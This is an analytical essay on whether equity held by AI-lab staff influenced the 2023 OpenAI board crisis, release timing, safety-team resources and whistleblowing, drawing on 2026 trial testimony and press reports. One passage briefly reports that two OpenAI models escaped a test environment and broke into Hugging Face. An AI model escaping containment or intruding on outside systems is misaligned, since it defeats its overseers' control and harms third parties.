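Murati had supplied most of the material for the memo against Altman, and Sutskever had written it, so loyalty can't explain why they signed the letter. In testimony that jurors watched in 2026, Murati said that Altman had not told her the truth about a safety review and had undermined her in her job. She still supported his return because she thought OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. Sutskever gave almost the same reason, testifying that he withdrew his support for the dismissal because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed". He called the reversal "a Hail Mary", according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026).

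The board's silence made this fear worse. Staff complained in the letter that the directors had still not explained the dismissal, and Nadella testified that Microsoft never got a clear explanation either. Toner told the court in 2026 that there had been "no one single cause", but a pattern in how Altman dealt with honesty and oversight (Fortune, 2026). A pattern of small incidents is harder to explain briefly than one serious offence, and the directors may have had legal reasons to say little. But staff could see the damage the dismissal was doing without knowing the reason for it.

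The letter is limited evidence of the signers' priorities, because the board hadn't told most of them about the incidents that McCauley confirmed. Half of those incidents involved safety reviews, which might have persuaded an employee who cared about the mission. An employee who knew about them and still signed would have been choosing Altman and the company over the board's safety concerns. Murati and Sutskever knew most of the evidence and signed anyway.

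### Sutskever's four billion dollars

Sutskever had more equity at stake than almost anyone. Hemmadi (2026), in *Sutskever had US$4B stake in OpenAI during board coup*, reports that Lightcap valued Sutskever's vested units at $4 billion in texts. Heath infers that Sutskever may have been OpenAI's largest individual holder. He is the only person known to have held a stake that large and voted on Altman's dismissal.

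Sutskever's vote to dismiss Altman would be strong evidence against the equity explanation if he knew it put his $4 billion at risk, since someone who cared mainly about the money would hardly have dismissed a popular chief executive weeks before a share sale. But he may not have realised this. He testified that he hadn't expected employees to "feel strongly either way" about Altman's dismissal. If he thought they would carry on working, he had no reason to expect the price of his units to fall.

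Sutskever changed sides after the danger to OpenAI became obvious. An investor would have done the same, and so would someone who had spent eight years building the company and couldn't bear to see it collapse. A lawyer for Musk asked him whether, on the Saturday after the dismissal, he had been worried about losing his equity, and he said no. The lawyer then asked what the equity had been worth, and Sutskever's own lawyer told him not to answer.

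His denial deserves some weight, because he gave it under oath and it fits his willingness to vote for the dismissal. But the question was about Saturday, two days before he signed the letter. He also still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified, and thought that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Few people in his position would find it easy to say, or even know, how much of their fear for the company came from their financial stake in it.

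### Safety staff and the mission

Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, signed the letter for a reason that the equity explanation doesn't predict. She told the jury she feared that OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she believed would be even less committed to AI safety. According to a trial report on Sarkari Forms, she thought Altman's return was the best way for OpenAI "to not disintegrate".

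By signing the letter, she was in effect helping to threaten a move to Microsoft that she hoped nobody would make. This strategy made sense only if the board was likely to give way. If the directors had refused, her signature would have made the outcome she feared a little more likely.

Campbell gave this account more than two years later, after leaving a company whose treatment of safety had disappointed her. People tend to remember their motives as better than they were, and she presumably also had equity. Still, her reasoning is quite specific. She compared the employers that were realistically available, without claiming to trust Altman, and a person committed to the mission might well have thought that way that weekend. Her account doesn't establish that most signers reasoned as she did, because she is one witness and few of them worked on safety.

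The underlying disagreement between the board and the staff was over whether OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission, as Toner had said. Her view had some basis in OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that gets close to AGI first and to help it instead, so the mission could in principle succeed without OpenAI. When a lawyer asked Sutskever about Toner's view, he said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which it would be right, but that in November 2023 the answer was "definitely" no.

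An employee who agreed with Sutskever would have seen no conflict between the mission and the value of their equity, since OpenAI's collapse would have damaged both. The directors thought the two might conflict. Most signers could easily and sincerely have believed that signing protected both the mission and their equity, so the letter is a poor test of whether staff put their equity first.

### Pressure to sign

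Employees deciding on Monday whether to sign could see that the executives had already sided with Altman. The letter was public and listed its signers, so if Altman returned, not signing might look like opposition to him. Employees with doubts risked little by signing, because it did not commit them to resign.

Each signature also gave the next person a better reason to sign. The employee with $8 million of units values a move to Microsoft at $4.5 million because she isn't sure of a full match. If the value of her units falls in proportion to the number of people who leave, staying is worth $7.2 million to her when a tenth of the staff go, so she stays. When six-tenths go, staying is worth only $3.2 million, and she is better off leaving. As more colleagues sign, she might therefore go from having no wish to leave to meaning her threat within a day, without changing her views on Altman, the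 board or the mission.

The same thing could happen to an employee who didn't care about money. A safety researcher needs colleagues, computing power and access to advanced models, and would have little to do at an OpenAI that had lost most of its engineers. If she expected the others to leave, joining them might give her the best chance of continuing her work. The signatures accumulated as quickly as one would expect from this kind of process, so their speed is weak evidence of what the first signers wanted.

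Some staff later admitted that they had not really wanted to go. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) relays anonymous interviews from Business Insider in which current and former employees described Microsoft as big, slow and bureaucratic. A former employee still in touch with current staff called the threat "sort of a bluff". Others were apparently willing to leave, but would have looked for jobs at other AI start-ups. The letter was still a credible threat, because the board could not tell who was bluffing and a few dozen resignations among the most senior researchers would have done serious damage.

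One employee in the same interviews gave the plainest statement of the financial motive for wanting Altman back. Altman was "not the best CEO", but "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake." The remark is anonymous and second-hand, and it doesn't show how many colleagues felt the same way. But an employee had little to gain by inventing it, since it doesn't flatter them or the company. It was also made within weeks of the events, whereas Campbell, Murati and Sutskever gave their reasons to lawyers long afterwards.

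### Did people with larger stakes sign more readily?

No public data link signatures to the size of signers' stakes, so nobody can check whether long-serving equity holders signed more readily than recent hires. Many signers were probably in their first year, because OpenAI had been hiring quickly. Under the usual terms, they would have had no vested units and so nothing to sell in the tender offer.

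Recent recruits who signed the letter could still have had a financial motive. The price of units had roughly tripled since the spring, so a $2 million grant made then would have been worth about $6 million at the tender price, if the employee stayed long enough to earn it. But recent recruits had less to lose that week than colleagues who had been waiting years to sell. If the recruits signed just as readily, they probably had reasons besides the sale.

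Even a full list of signers and their holdings would provide little evidence about whether equity influenced signing, because nearly everyone signed. About 45 of the 770 employees hadn't signed by Tuesday's count. If the employees were split into equal halves by size of stake, and all 45 were in the half with smaller stakes, 100 percent of the larger holders and 88 percent of the smaller holders would have signed. That gap of 12 percentage points is the largest possible between the two halves. It could also have explanations other than equity, since some of the 45 may have been on leave and large holders tended to be senior people with closer ties to Altman.

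The order in which people signed would be more useful. The first hundred signers took a bigger risk than the last hundred, because they couldn't know that almost all their colleagues would join them. The equity explanation would gain some support if long-serving staff with large unsold holdings were more likely to be among the first hundred than others of the same rank and team. It would gain more if signing had slowed after Scott promised to match everyone's pay, but almost everyone had already signed by then.

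## Whether equity speeds up releases and weakens safety work

The November 2023 letter concerned who should run OpenAI. AI companies far more often decide when to release a model, how long to test it and how much computing power to give safety researchers, so equity could do more damage by influencing those decisions than by contributing to another staff revolt.

In the usual account of how equity speeds up releases, a new model brings in revenue or attention, and investors then pay a higher price in the next funding round. Staff sell some of their equity at that price, so they come to favour quick releases. This changes what the company does only if staff also have some influence over release dates.

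### From a release to a share sale

A successful release can shift spending within weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. According to Mint's *Anthropic mulls new AI model ahead of IPO*, which relays a Reuters report, Astra soon accounted for about 13 percent of business spending on AI, compared with about 8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable. Those figures come from Ramp, a corporate expense management company. On OpenRouter, which routes developers' requests to different models, users spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in over two and a half years.

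OpenAI was in early talks about a funding round at a valuation of more than $1.2 trillion, according to Inc. Russia, up from $852 billion in March. It is hard to tell how much of such a rise comes from one model, because investors are also paying for growth that was already under way. Some investors told Reuters that they were reassessing Anthropic's position. Others said that Astra was no immediate major threat to Anthropic and that they expected the ranking of AI developers to change often as new models came out. If a lead lasts only a few months, a company gains most by having the newest model when investors set the price.

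The link between funding rounds and staff sales is the best documented part of the account. In August 2026, OpenAI's staff sold at the valuation from the March round, and Insider.gr's *Η OpenAI ολοκλήρωσε την πώληση μετοχών ύψους 7 δισ. ενόψει ενδεχόμενης IPO* reports that the sale had been in progress since that round closed. A model released in June would therefore not have raised the price staff received in August. The price depends on when investors agree to it, which can be months before staff are paid.

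Suppose an engineer has $2 million of equity, and a new model would raise its price by 10 percent. The safety team wants two more months of testing, which would push the release past the date when investors set the price for the coming sale. If she plans to sell half her equity in that sale, the delay costs her $100,000. The half she keeps will still gain value when investors price the model into a later round, and she could avoid the loss by selling later if she trusts that there will be another sale. She therefore has a financial incentive to cut testing short, but it is smaller than the $200,000 that the model adds to her stake.

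There is much less evidence that staff want faster releases. The anonymous employee who said in 2023 that millions of dollars were at stake was talking about Altman's dismissal, not a product release. Executives set the release dates, so engineers influence them mostly through how they report a model's faults and how hard they argue for more testing.

### ChatGPT and GPT-4 Turbo

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, without first telling its board. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said in a podcast interview reported by Fortune (2024). She repeated the account under oath in May 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026).

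Bret Taylor, by then OpenAI's chair, replied in 2024 that he was disappointed that Helen Toner had returned to these issues. He cited an independent review, which had concluded that the old board did not dismiss Altman over product safety or the pace of development. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with McCauley's later testimony that half of the incidents behind the dismissal involved safety reviews.

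The timing of ChatGPT's launch is consistent with a financial motive, because OpenAI had begun preparing a staff sale that autumn. But OpenAI launched it quietly, describing it simply as a model that "interacts in a conversational way" (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Anyone hoping to raise the price of their units would have had little reason to expect much from the launch. The price also didn't rise sharply at once. OpenAI's valuation went from roughly $20 billion in 2021 to $29 billion in April 2023, and tripled only later that year.

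The board's lack of information mattered whatever the chief executive's motive for moving fast. McCauley testified that she had thought OpenAI's structure would resist pressure from investors, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported, but directors could do their job only if the company's leaders kept them informed. A chief executive who left the board uninformed could defeat that structure as easily out of pride or competitiveness as for money.

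The GPT-4 Turbo dispute was over whether the model had to go to the deployment safety board, which OpenAI shared with Microsoft. Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's legal department had exempted the model (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Musk's lawyers went further and argued that Altman had released the model without a safety review. Their expert on nonprofits, David Schizer, told the jury that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, but he was assuming that the lawyers' account was true.

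OpenAI's lawyers challenged Schizer's expertise, pointing out that he knew nothing about AI technology. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that the company defends its wider safety record by pointing to its published model evaluations and safety framework.

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo on November 6, 2023, while it was preparing the staff sale at $86 billion. A well-received model might have helped keep buyers interested, although they had been discussing a price in that range for weeks. Altman, who was accused of avoiding the review, said he had no equity in OpenAI. The complaint reached the board through Murati and Sutskever, and Sutskever's vested units were worth $4 billion. These roles are hard to explain by equity, because if it were the main influence, one would expect the people with the largest stakes to want to skip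 the review.

Altman may have had less direct financial interests. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that the directors were surprised to learn that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. He said he didn't benefit from it. Even if he had, that would be a strange reason to hurry one version of GPT-4. Competition explains the hurry better, and so does the wish to show developers something new, since OpenAI presented the model at its first developer conference.

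### GPT-4o and the safety teams

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed safety testing of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a May launch date. Staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

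This case fits the equity account better than the others. The launch came in May, investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion that autumn, and staff sold shares to SoftBank at that valuation soon afterwards. But the employees who complained to the newspaper presumably had equity too, and they wanted more time. OpenAI also launched the model one day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests it chose the date with a competitor in mind. With a few more weeks of testing, the model would still have launched well before the autumn round, so staff who cared only about the share price had little to gain from rushing.

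Safety and revenue conflict more clearly over computing power, because a chip that runs alignment experiments can't serve customers at the same time. In July 2023, OpenAI created the Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. OpenAI was buying chips quickly, so this amount would become a smaller share of its total. If the total tripled, the team's share would be less than 7 percent.

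Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received what OpenAI had promised and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. When Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, resigned that month, he said his researchers had sometimes struggled for computing power. Altman publicly agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

Equity could have influenced the managers who refused the requests, but a manager with a product to launch and too few chips would probably have refused them even without equity. The members of the Superalignment team also held equity, and they kept asking. The two groups differed in the work they were responsible for. Investors' expectations may also have mattered, since OpenAI had to show growing revenue to raise the money for more chips.

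OpenAI closed the Superalignment team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had resigned, and said it would spread the work across its research groups. That October it closed the AGI Readiness team, which had studied whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AGI. Campbell, who worked on that team, told the jury in 2026 that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more focused on commercial products. Members of the closed teams could look for other jobs in the company, but she left because she saw no opening for the work she wanted to do. She said it "would be difficult to achieve the mission without that kind of work being done."

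Under cross-examination, Campbell accepted that commercial products needed a lot of computing power, though she said the mission did not necessarily need it. She also agreed that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI, but called this a speculative opinion.

Nothing on the public record connects either closure to equity. Small research teams cost little compared with training a model, so closing them would hardly have changed OpenAI's valuation, and the bad publicity could have lowered it. A change in product strategy is enough to explain the closures. Staff equity may have made that strategy more popular inside the company, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

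### Models that companies held back

Large stakes do not seem to reliably make staff favour release. Nothing caps what Anthropic's staff can earn, yet in April 2026 the company decided to offer a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited number of organisations. It judged a wide commercial release too dangerous because of what the model could do in cyberattacks, according to the Greek news site Enikos' *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*.

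Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later listed the Mythos delay among decisions that had cost the company money. He was answering Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate who had asked what Anthropic really stood for. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the decisions on the list were expensive but thinks other considerations compelled several of them. Calvin's own list included deals for $500 billion of computing power and a new version of Anthropic's safety policy that, in his view, dropped the company's promises to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't show that the risks were under control.

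An AI company has self-interested reasons to hold back a model like Mythos. If criminals had used it to attack hospitals or banks, Anthropic would have faced lawsuits and probably new regulation, and its equity would have lost value. Limited access can also make a product look impressive. Anthropic kept growing despite the delay, with annualised revenue rising from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $65 billion by the end of July. It might have grown faster with Mythos on general sale, but nobody outside Anthropic can say by how much.

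The case shows that a company whose staff hold very large uncapped stakes can finish a model and decline to sell it widely. It is weaker evidence of what those staff wanted, because their leaders made the decision and a cautious investor might have made the same one.

The US government prompted some other delays in 2026, so they provide very little evidence about the effects of equity. Anthropic followed Mythos with a restricted version, Fable 5, but withdrew it when the government raised national security concerns. The government approved a modified version at the end of June. The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* reports that OpenAI also held back a model at the government's request.

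The companies' own pauses were short. OpenAI stopped some of its testing in July after two of its models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. Pauses this short cost a company something but have little effect on its value.

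### Calls to slow down before a stock listing

A week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition to the US government. The signers included Amodei, Meta's Shengjia Zhao and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*). Altman did not sign, but he said the same day that the industry might have to pace its development to give society time to adapt.

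Many of these people hold valuable equity, so their support for a slowdown is some evidence that equity doesn't control their views. That evidence is limited because they asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI research, and did not commit their own employers to delay anything. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had moved to another lab, commented that he would like labs to start designing such tools voluntarily (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

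Suppose an employee has $4 million of equity in her company. If the company alone holds back a model for six months, it loses customers and a tenth of its value, which costs her $400,000. If all its rivals wait too, it keeps its customers and saves on training, and its value rises by 2 percent, which earns her $80,000. She could sign a petition for a joint slowdown and oppose a delay by her company alone, and both positions would be in her financial interest. She would show that she was willing to give up money only if she supported a delay that rivals didn't share.

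*'개발 속도 조절' 주장하지만 속셈은 복잡한 美 AI기업들* (정, 2026) applies the same reasoning to the AI companies calling for slower development. If they compete less, they can spend less on training while their existing products keep earning, and higher profits are especially welcome before a stock listing. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that nobody should pretend their motive was altruistic, and that companies worried about superintelligence could simply agree not to build it.

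On September 12, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, while Anthropic was preparing to list its shares. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four largest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (WYSO, 2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI would delay its listing until 2027 because of safety concerns.

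The delayed listing is poor evidence of a sacrifice. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* points out that OpenAI had already indicated it was unlikely to be ready in 2026. The New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was considering a delay because of its valuation. A company can also postpone a listing without delaying its models.

Amodei's essay deserves to be taken more seriously because it could have reduced the price of Anthropic's shares. Hindustan Times said the banks handling the listing might postpone it or lower the valuation. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the pledges also unsettled some start-up customers. Anthropic's advisers and existing investors, however, argued that slower releases would do little harm because its current models already earned so much. They had an interest in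 reassuring buyers, but if they were right, the essay put less money at risk.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei called for restraint when Anthropic was ahead in the race. The leading company has the most to gain if everyone slows down together. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) makes the related criticism that Anthropic promised only one unilateral step, which was to let independent evaluators work inside the company and freely publish unfavourable findings. Any actual slowing depended on rivals and governments. Letting in evaluators is still a real concession, because they could publish something damaging just before a listing.

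Less than a week after the essay, three sources told Reuters that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model before its listing to counter Astra's success (*Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The company was also weighing the model's safety, and it declined to comment. This is the clearest reported case of a financial event putting pressure on a release decision. But in the Reuters account, the pressure came from a rival's success and from outside investors. Staff stood to gain a lot from a high listing price and may well have shared the investors' hopes, but no source described them as pushing for the release.

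In late October, Anthropic filed its S-1, the document that tells investors about a company before it lists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone. The business plan also relies on using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic told investors it would lose to rivals if it failed at this. In a September essay, Amodei had given the same process as a reason to slow down. Anthropic also acknowledged in the filing that new models could arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them properly (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

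Amodei (2026) answered some of this criticism in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. He also set out principles for legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. Any such law would also bind Anthropic's rivals, so supporting it would cost shareholders much less than slowing down alone.

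### Google's ordinary shares

If equity is an important cause of fast releases, Google should be slower to release than OpenAI, because a successful product raises the value of its AI researchers' stock by a much smaller percentage. Suppose a new chatbot adds $10 billion to its maker's value. In early 2023, that would have been 34 percent of OpenAI's value but less than 1 percent of the roughly $1.2 trillion that Google's parent company was worth. An employee with a $1 million stake would have gained about $345,000 at OpenAI and about $8,300 at Google. Google's researchers could also sell their stock on any trading day once it vested, so they had no reason to rush a release before an occasional share sale.

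Google had long led the world in AI research and moved cautiously, but OpenAI's success with ChatGPT convinced Google's leaders and investors that they had to speed up, according to Axios' *Open letters can't slow AI's juggernaut* (2024). The earlier caution fits the idea that start-up equity speeds up releases, although a company with a profitable search engine had other reasons to be careful with a chatbot that made things up. The later hurry doesn't fit, because Google's staff held the same kind of stock before and after ChatGPT. Competition was enough to speed the company up without start-up equity.

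Research on AI companies' incentives has the same difficulty separating the effects of staff equity from ordinary commercial pressure. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies, including Google DeepMind, and six American universities. The companies concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and only 4 percent of their papers dealt with high-stakes problems in use, such as persuasion, misinformation and medical errors. Strauss and colleagues attribute this to business incentives, but the share was only 6 percent at the universities, whose researchers aren't paid in AI companies' equity.

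Delaney and colleagues found that 39 percent of the 80 safety papers they collected from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were about making better use of human feedback, which also makes chatbots more useful to customers. None of the 80 was about the risks of AI systems interacting with each other. Companies may prefer safety work that improves their products, and Google DeepMind's inclusion suggests that this isn't limited to start-ups. Neither study measured what employees were paid or what they owned.

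A more direct test would check whether companies spend less time testing models they release shortly before investors set a new share price than they spend testing other models. The company's own interest in a high price when it raises money could also explain shorter testing. Shorter testing would point to staff equity only if it were most pronounced before funding rounds that staff expected to be followed by a sale of their own shares.

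## Whether equity affects what staff and former staff say

The public learned about the rushed testing of GPT-4o, and about the computing power the Superalignment team never got, largely because people who had worked at OpenAI talked. If equity keeps such people quiet, it could weaken safety even if it doesn't affect anyone's decision about a release.

### Two ways to lose money by speaking

A critic who holds equity in a company can lose money if the criticism lowers the equity's value, or if the company retaliates by cancelling the equity or blocking its sale.

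Most staff and former staff would lose little money if their criticism lowered the company's value. OpenAI's average grant in 2025 was about three millionths of the company, so criticism that took $1 billion off OpenAI's value would cost the holder of one such grant $3,000. A stake that small gives an employee little financial reason to keep quiet for shareholders, just as it gives little reason to work harder for them. Brockman, with his $30 billion stake, would lose about $35 million from the same $1 billion drop.

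Employees who criticize the company could lose all their equity if it retaliates. For an employee with $2 million of vested equity, even a 5 percent chance that the company will cancel it means an expected loss of $100,000. People may keep quiet because the company could do this, even if it never does. Former staff are still at risk if the company decides when they can sell.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

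*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) revealed in May 2024 that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused stood to lose equity they had already earned.

When people joined OpenAI, they signed paperwork that made their vested units depend on signing a "general release" within 60 days of leaving. Such a release is normally just a promise not to sue, and few recruits gave the line much thought. The document they received on leaving also permanently banned them from disparaging OpenAI and prohibited them from telling anyone that the agreement existed.

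Employers often pay departing staff extra for promises like these. OpenAI offered only the vested equity, which staff thought they already owned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

Vox obtained hundreds of pages of the documents and published some of them. In two cases, OpenAI gave people seven days to sign. When one of them asked for two more weeks to review the agreement, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". Most people gave in to the pressure and signed.

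One former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped talking about cancelling his units and told him that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. Because there were no profits to share, excluding him could make his units almost worthless to him for years, and OpenAI could still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

The Aestas agreement gave OpenAI the power to make both threats. It contained the 60-day rule, let the company control who could sell, and allowed it to reduce to zero the vested holdings of anyone it dismissed.

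Altman apologised the day after Piper's first story. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. But Kwon's signature was on a letter that plainly stated the 60-day rule, Lightcap had signed the non-disparagement agreement, and Altman had signed the Aestas agreement in April 2023.

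Executives sign many documents they haven't read closely, so Altman's signature doesn't prove that he knew, but it makes him harder to excuse if he didn't. It made little difference to departing employees whether the threat came from Altman or from a lawyer's template, because they had a week to decide either way.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned two years later. He refused to sign the agreement, putting about $2 million of equity at risk, according to TIME. He estimated that the equity would have made up at least 85 percent of his family's wealth.

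Kokotajlo wrote at the time that he wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI, but wasn't yet sure what he would say and was a little scared of media attention. He was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining. He expected to give up about $2 million so that he could state his opinion of the company later.

This is unusually good evidence that he put something else ahead of his equity. Before OpenAI promised to let people keep their units, he wrote about his as something he had given up, and he had nothing obvious to gain from refusing to sign. But it is weak evidence of how his colleagues would have behaved. Someone who shared all his concerns might still have signed because they had children to support or could not think of anything they would want to say in public.

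### OpenAI's reversal

Within a week of Piper's story, OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company told former employees it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. OpenAI also released them from their promises not to criticise it, unless it had made the same promise in return.

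These commitments did not cover everything the company had threatened. When Vox published the documents, OpenAI had not promised to let critics and people who hadn't signed join share sales. A spokesperson said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company didn't expect this to change. Former employees sold shares in the October 2025 tender, according to Mint's *OpenAI staff cashed out 6.6 billion dollars in one day, says report*, but nobody has published a list of sellers that would show whether critics were among them.

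Even after the release, at least one former employee who had received OpenAI's message believed the secrecy clause still barred them from acknowledging that the agreement had ever existed. They said nothing in public until the company gave them permission.

### The Right to Warn letter

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them, including Kokotajlo, were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had links to Google DeepMind. The group wrote that AI companies had strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would not be enough to change this. OpenAI's capped-profit form was the best-known such structure.

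The letter asked companies to accept four principles:

1. They would not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by "hindering any vested economic benefit".
2. They would give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. They would let staff raise concerns in public too, provided that trade secrets were protected.
4. They would not retaliate against people who disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

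The first principle is worded broadly enough to cover exclusion from a tender offer as well as cancellation. The signers also conceded that once an adequate anonymous process of the kind described in the second principle existed, staff should use it before going public.

All four signers who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous, while five of the seven who had left gave their names. Neel Nanda, the only signer then working at Google DeepMind, also gave his name. Google's staff can freely sell their vested stock, so we would expect this difference between current staff at the two companies if control over equity kept people quiet. But OpenAI's staff had jobs to lose as well as equity, the letter was aimed mainly at their company, and one named signer at Google is very little evidence.

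### What the law protects

Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but much of what AI safety staff worry about is legal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that these laws offered Kokotajlo little help. OpenAI backed down because of the press coverage.

California has since passed an AI safety law with whistleblower protections. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for them and weakened the safeguards critics of the industry had wanted.

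Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger to the public. Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

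Days after Grassley's attempt, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. The researchers called this a pretext and said OpenAI was punishing them for being outspoken about safety or working with outside researchers. Balesni wrote that he had never shared the company's intellectual property. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three warned OpenAI's safety leaders in a letter that their dismissal was having a chilling effect on former colleagues.

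Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI as saying that California law generally protects disclosures inside a company or to the government, but not to private organisations or the press. He thought disclosures to outside safety groups probably shouldn't have legal protection. Nobody outside the dispute yet knows what information the researchers shared, if any, so it is too early to say who is right.

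Equity makes dismissal more expensive for employees even when the company leaves their vested shares alone, because they lose the unvested ones. Under OpenAI's usual four-year schedule, someone with a $1.5 million grant who lost their job after a year would forfeit $1.125 million. Another company might replace that money, particularly for a well-known researcher. An employee who can't count on such an offer has good reason to be careful about whom they talk to.

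### Stock options and accounting fraud

The closest statistical evidence on whether equity keeps staff silent comes from companies accused of falsifying their accounts. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examines whether such companies gave ordinary staff more stock options during the misreporting, and whether the options discouraged staff from exposing it.

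False accounts can keep a share price high, which makes options more valuable. Suppose an employee has 1,000 options to buy shares at $20 each. The shares trade at $30 but would fall to $18 if the fraud came out. Her options are worth $10,000 as long as no one reveals the fraud, but they would be worth nothing if she could exercise them only after it came out.

Call and colleagues studied 663 companies that faced litigation over misreporting between 1996 and 2011 (Fortune, 2017), in 784 shareholder class actions (Posner, 2016). During the alleged violations, ordinary employees' options averaged 2.49 percent of all shares at the accused companies and 1.62 percent at similar companies. The accused companies also granted 14 percent more options during the alleged violations than they did in other years. Among the accused companies, those that granted more options to ordinary staff were more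 likely to avoid allegations by whistleblowers.

The results fit the theory that managers used options to keep employees quiet, but they don't establish it. In a published discussion of the study, Sloan calls the evidence "largely circumstantial" and finds it puzzling in several respects. A simpler possibility is that companies hiding bad results are short of cash and pay people in options instead. Oyer and Schaefer found that companies losing cash were more likely to have broad option plans, without any suggestion of fraud.

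The sample may also understate the effect, because it includes only companies that ended up in court. If generous options kept a fraud secret for good, nobody sued and the company is not in the data.

Later research is mixed. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (2019) describes a study in which large grants to ordinary staff were associated with those who monitor a company's accounts paying closer attention to their quality. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* presents an argument that equity could encourage people to report fraud, since stopping it early protects the company's long-term value. That argument is stronger for someone who must hold shares for years than for someone who can sell next month.

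Exposing a fraud differs from warning about AI, which limits how far the options study applies to OpenAI. One employee with proof of false accounts can bring down the share price, so speaking out can greatly reduce the value of their own equity, whereas most critics would lose little this way. An AI researcher more often has a forecast that a future system will be dangerous, or a complaint about a skipped test. Investors may ignore both, especially if the harm would fall on people outside the company.

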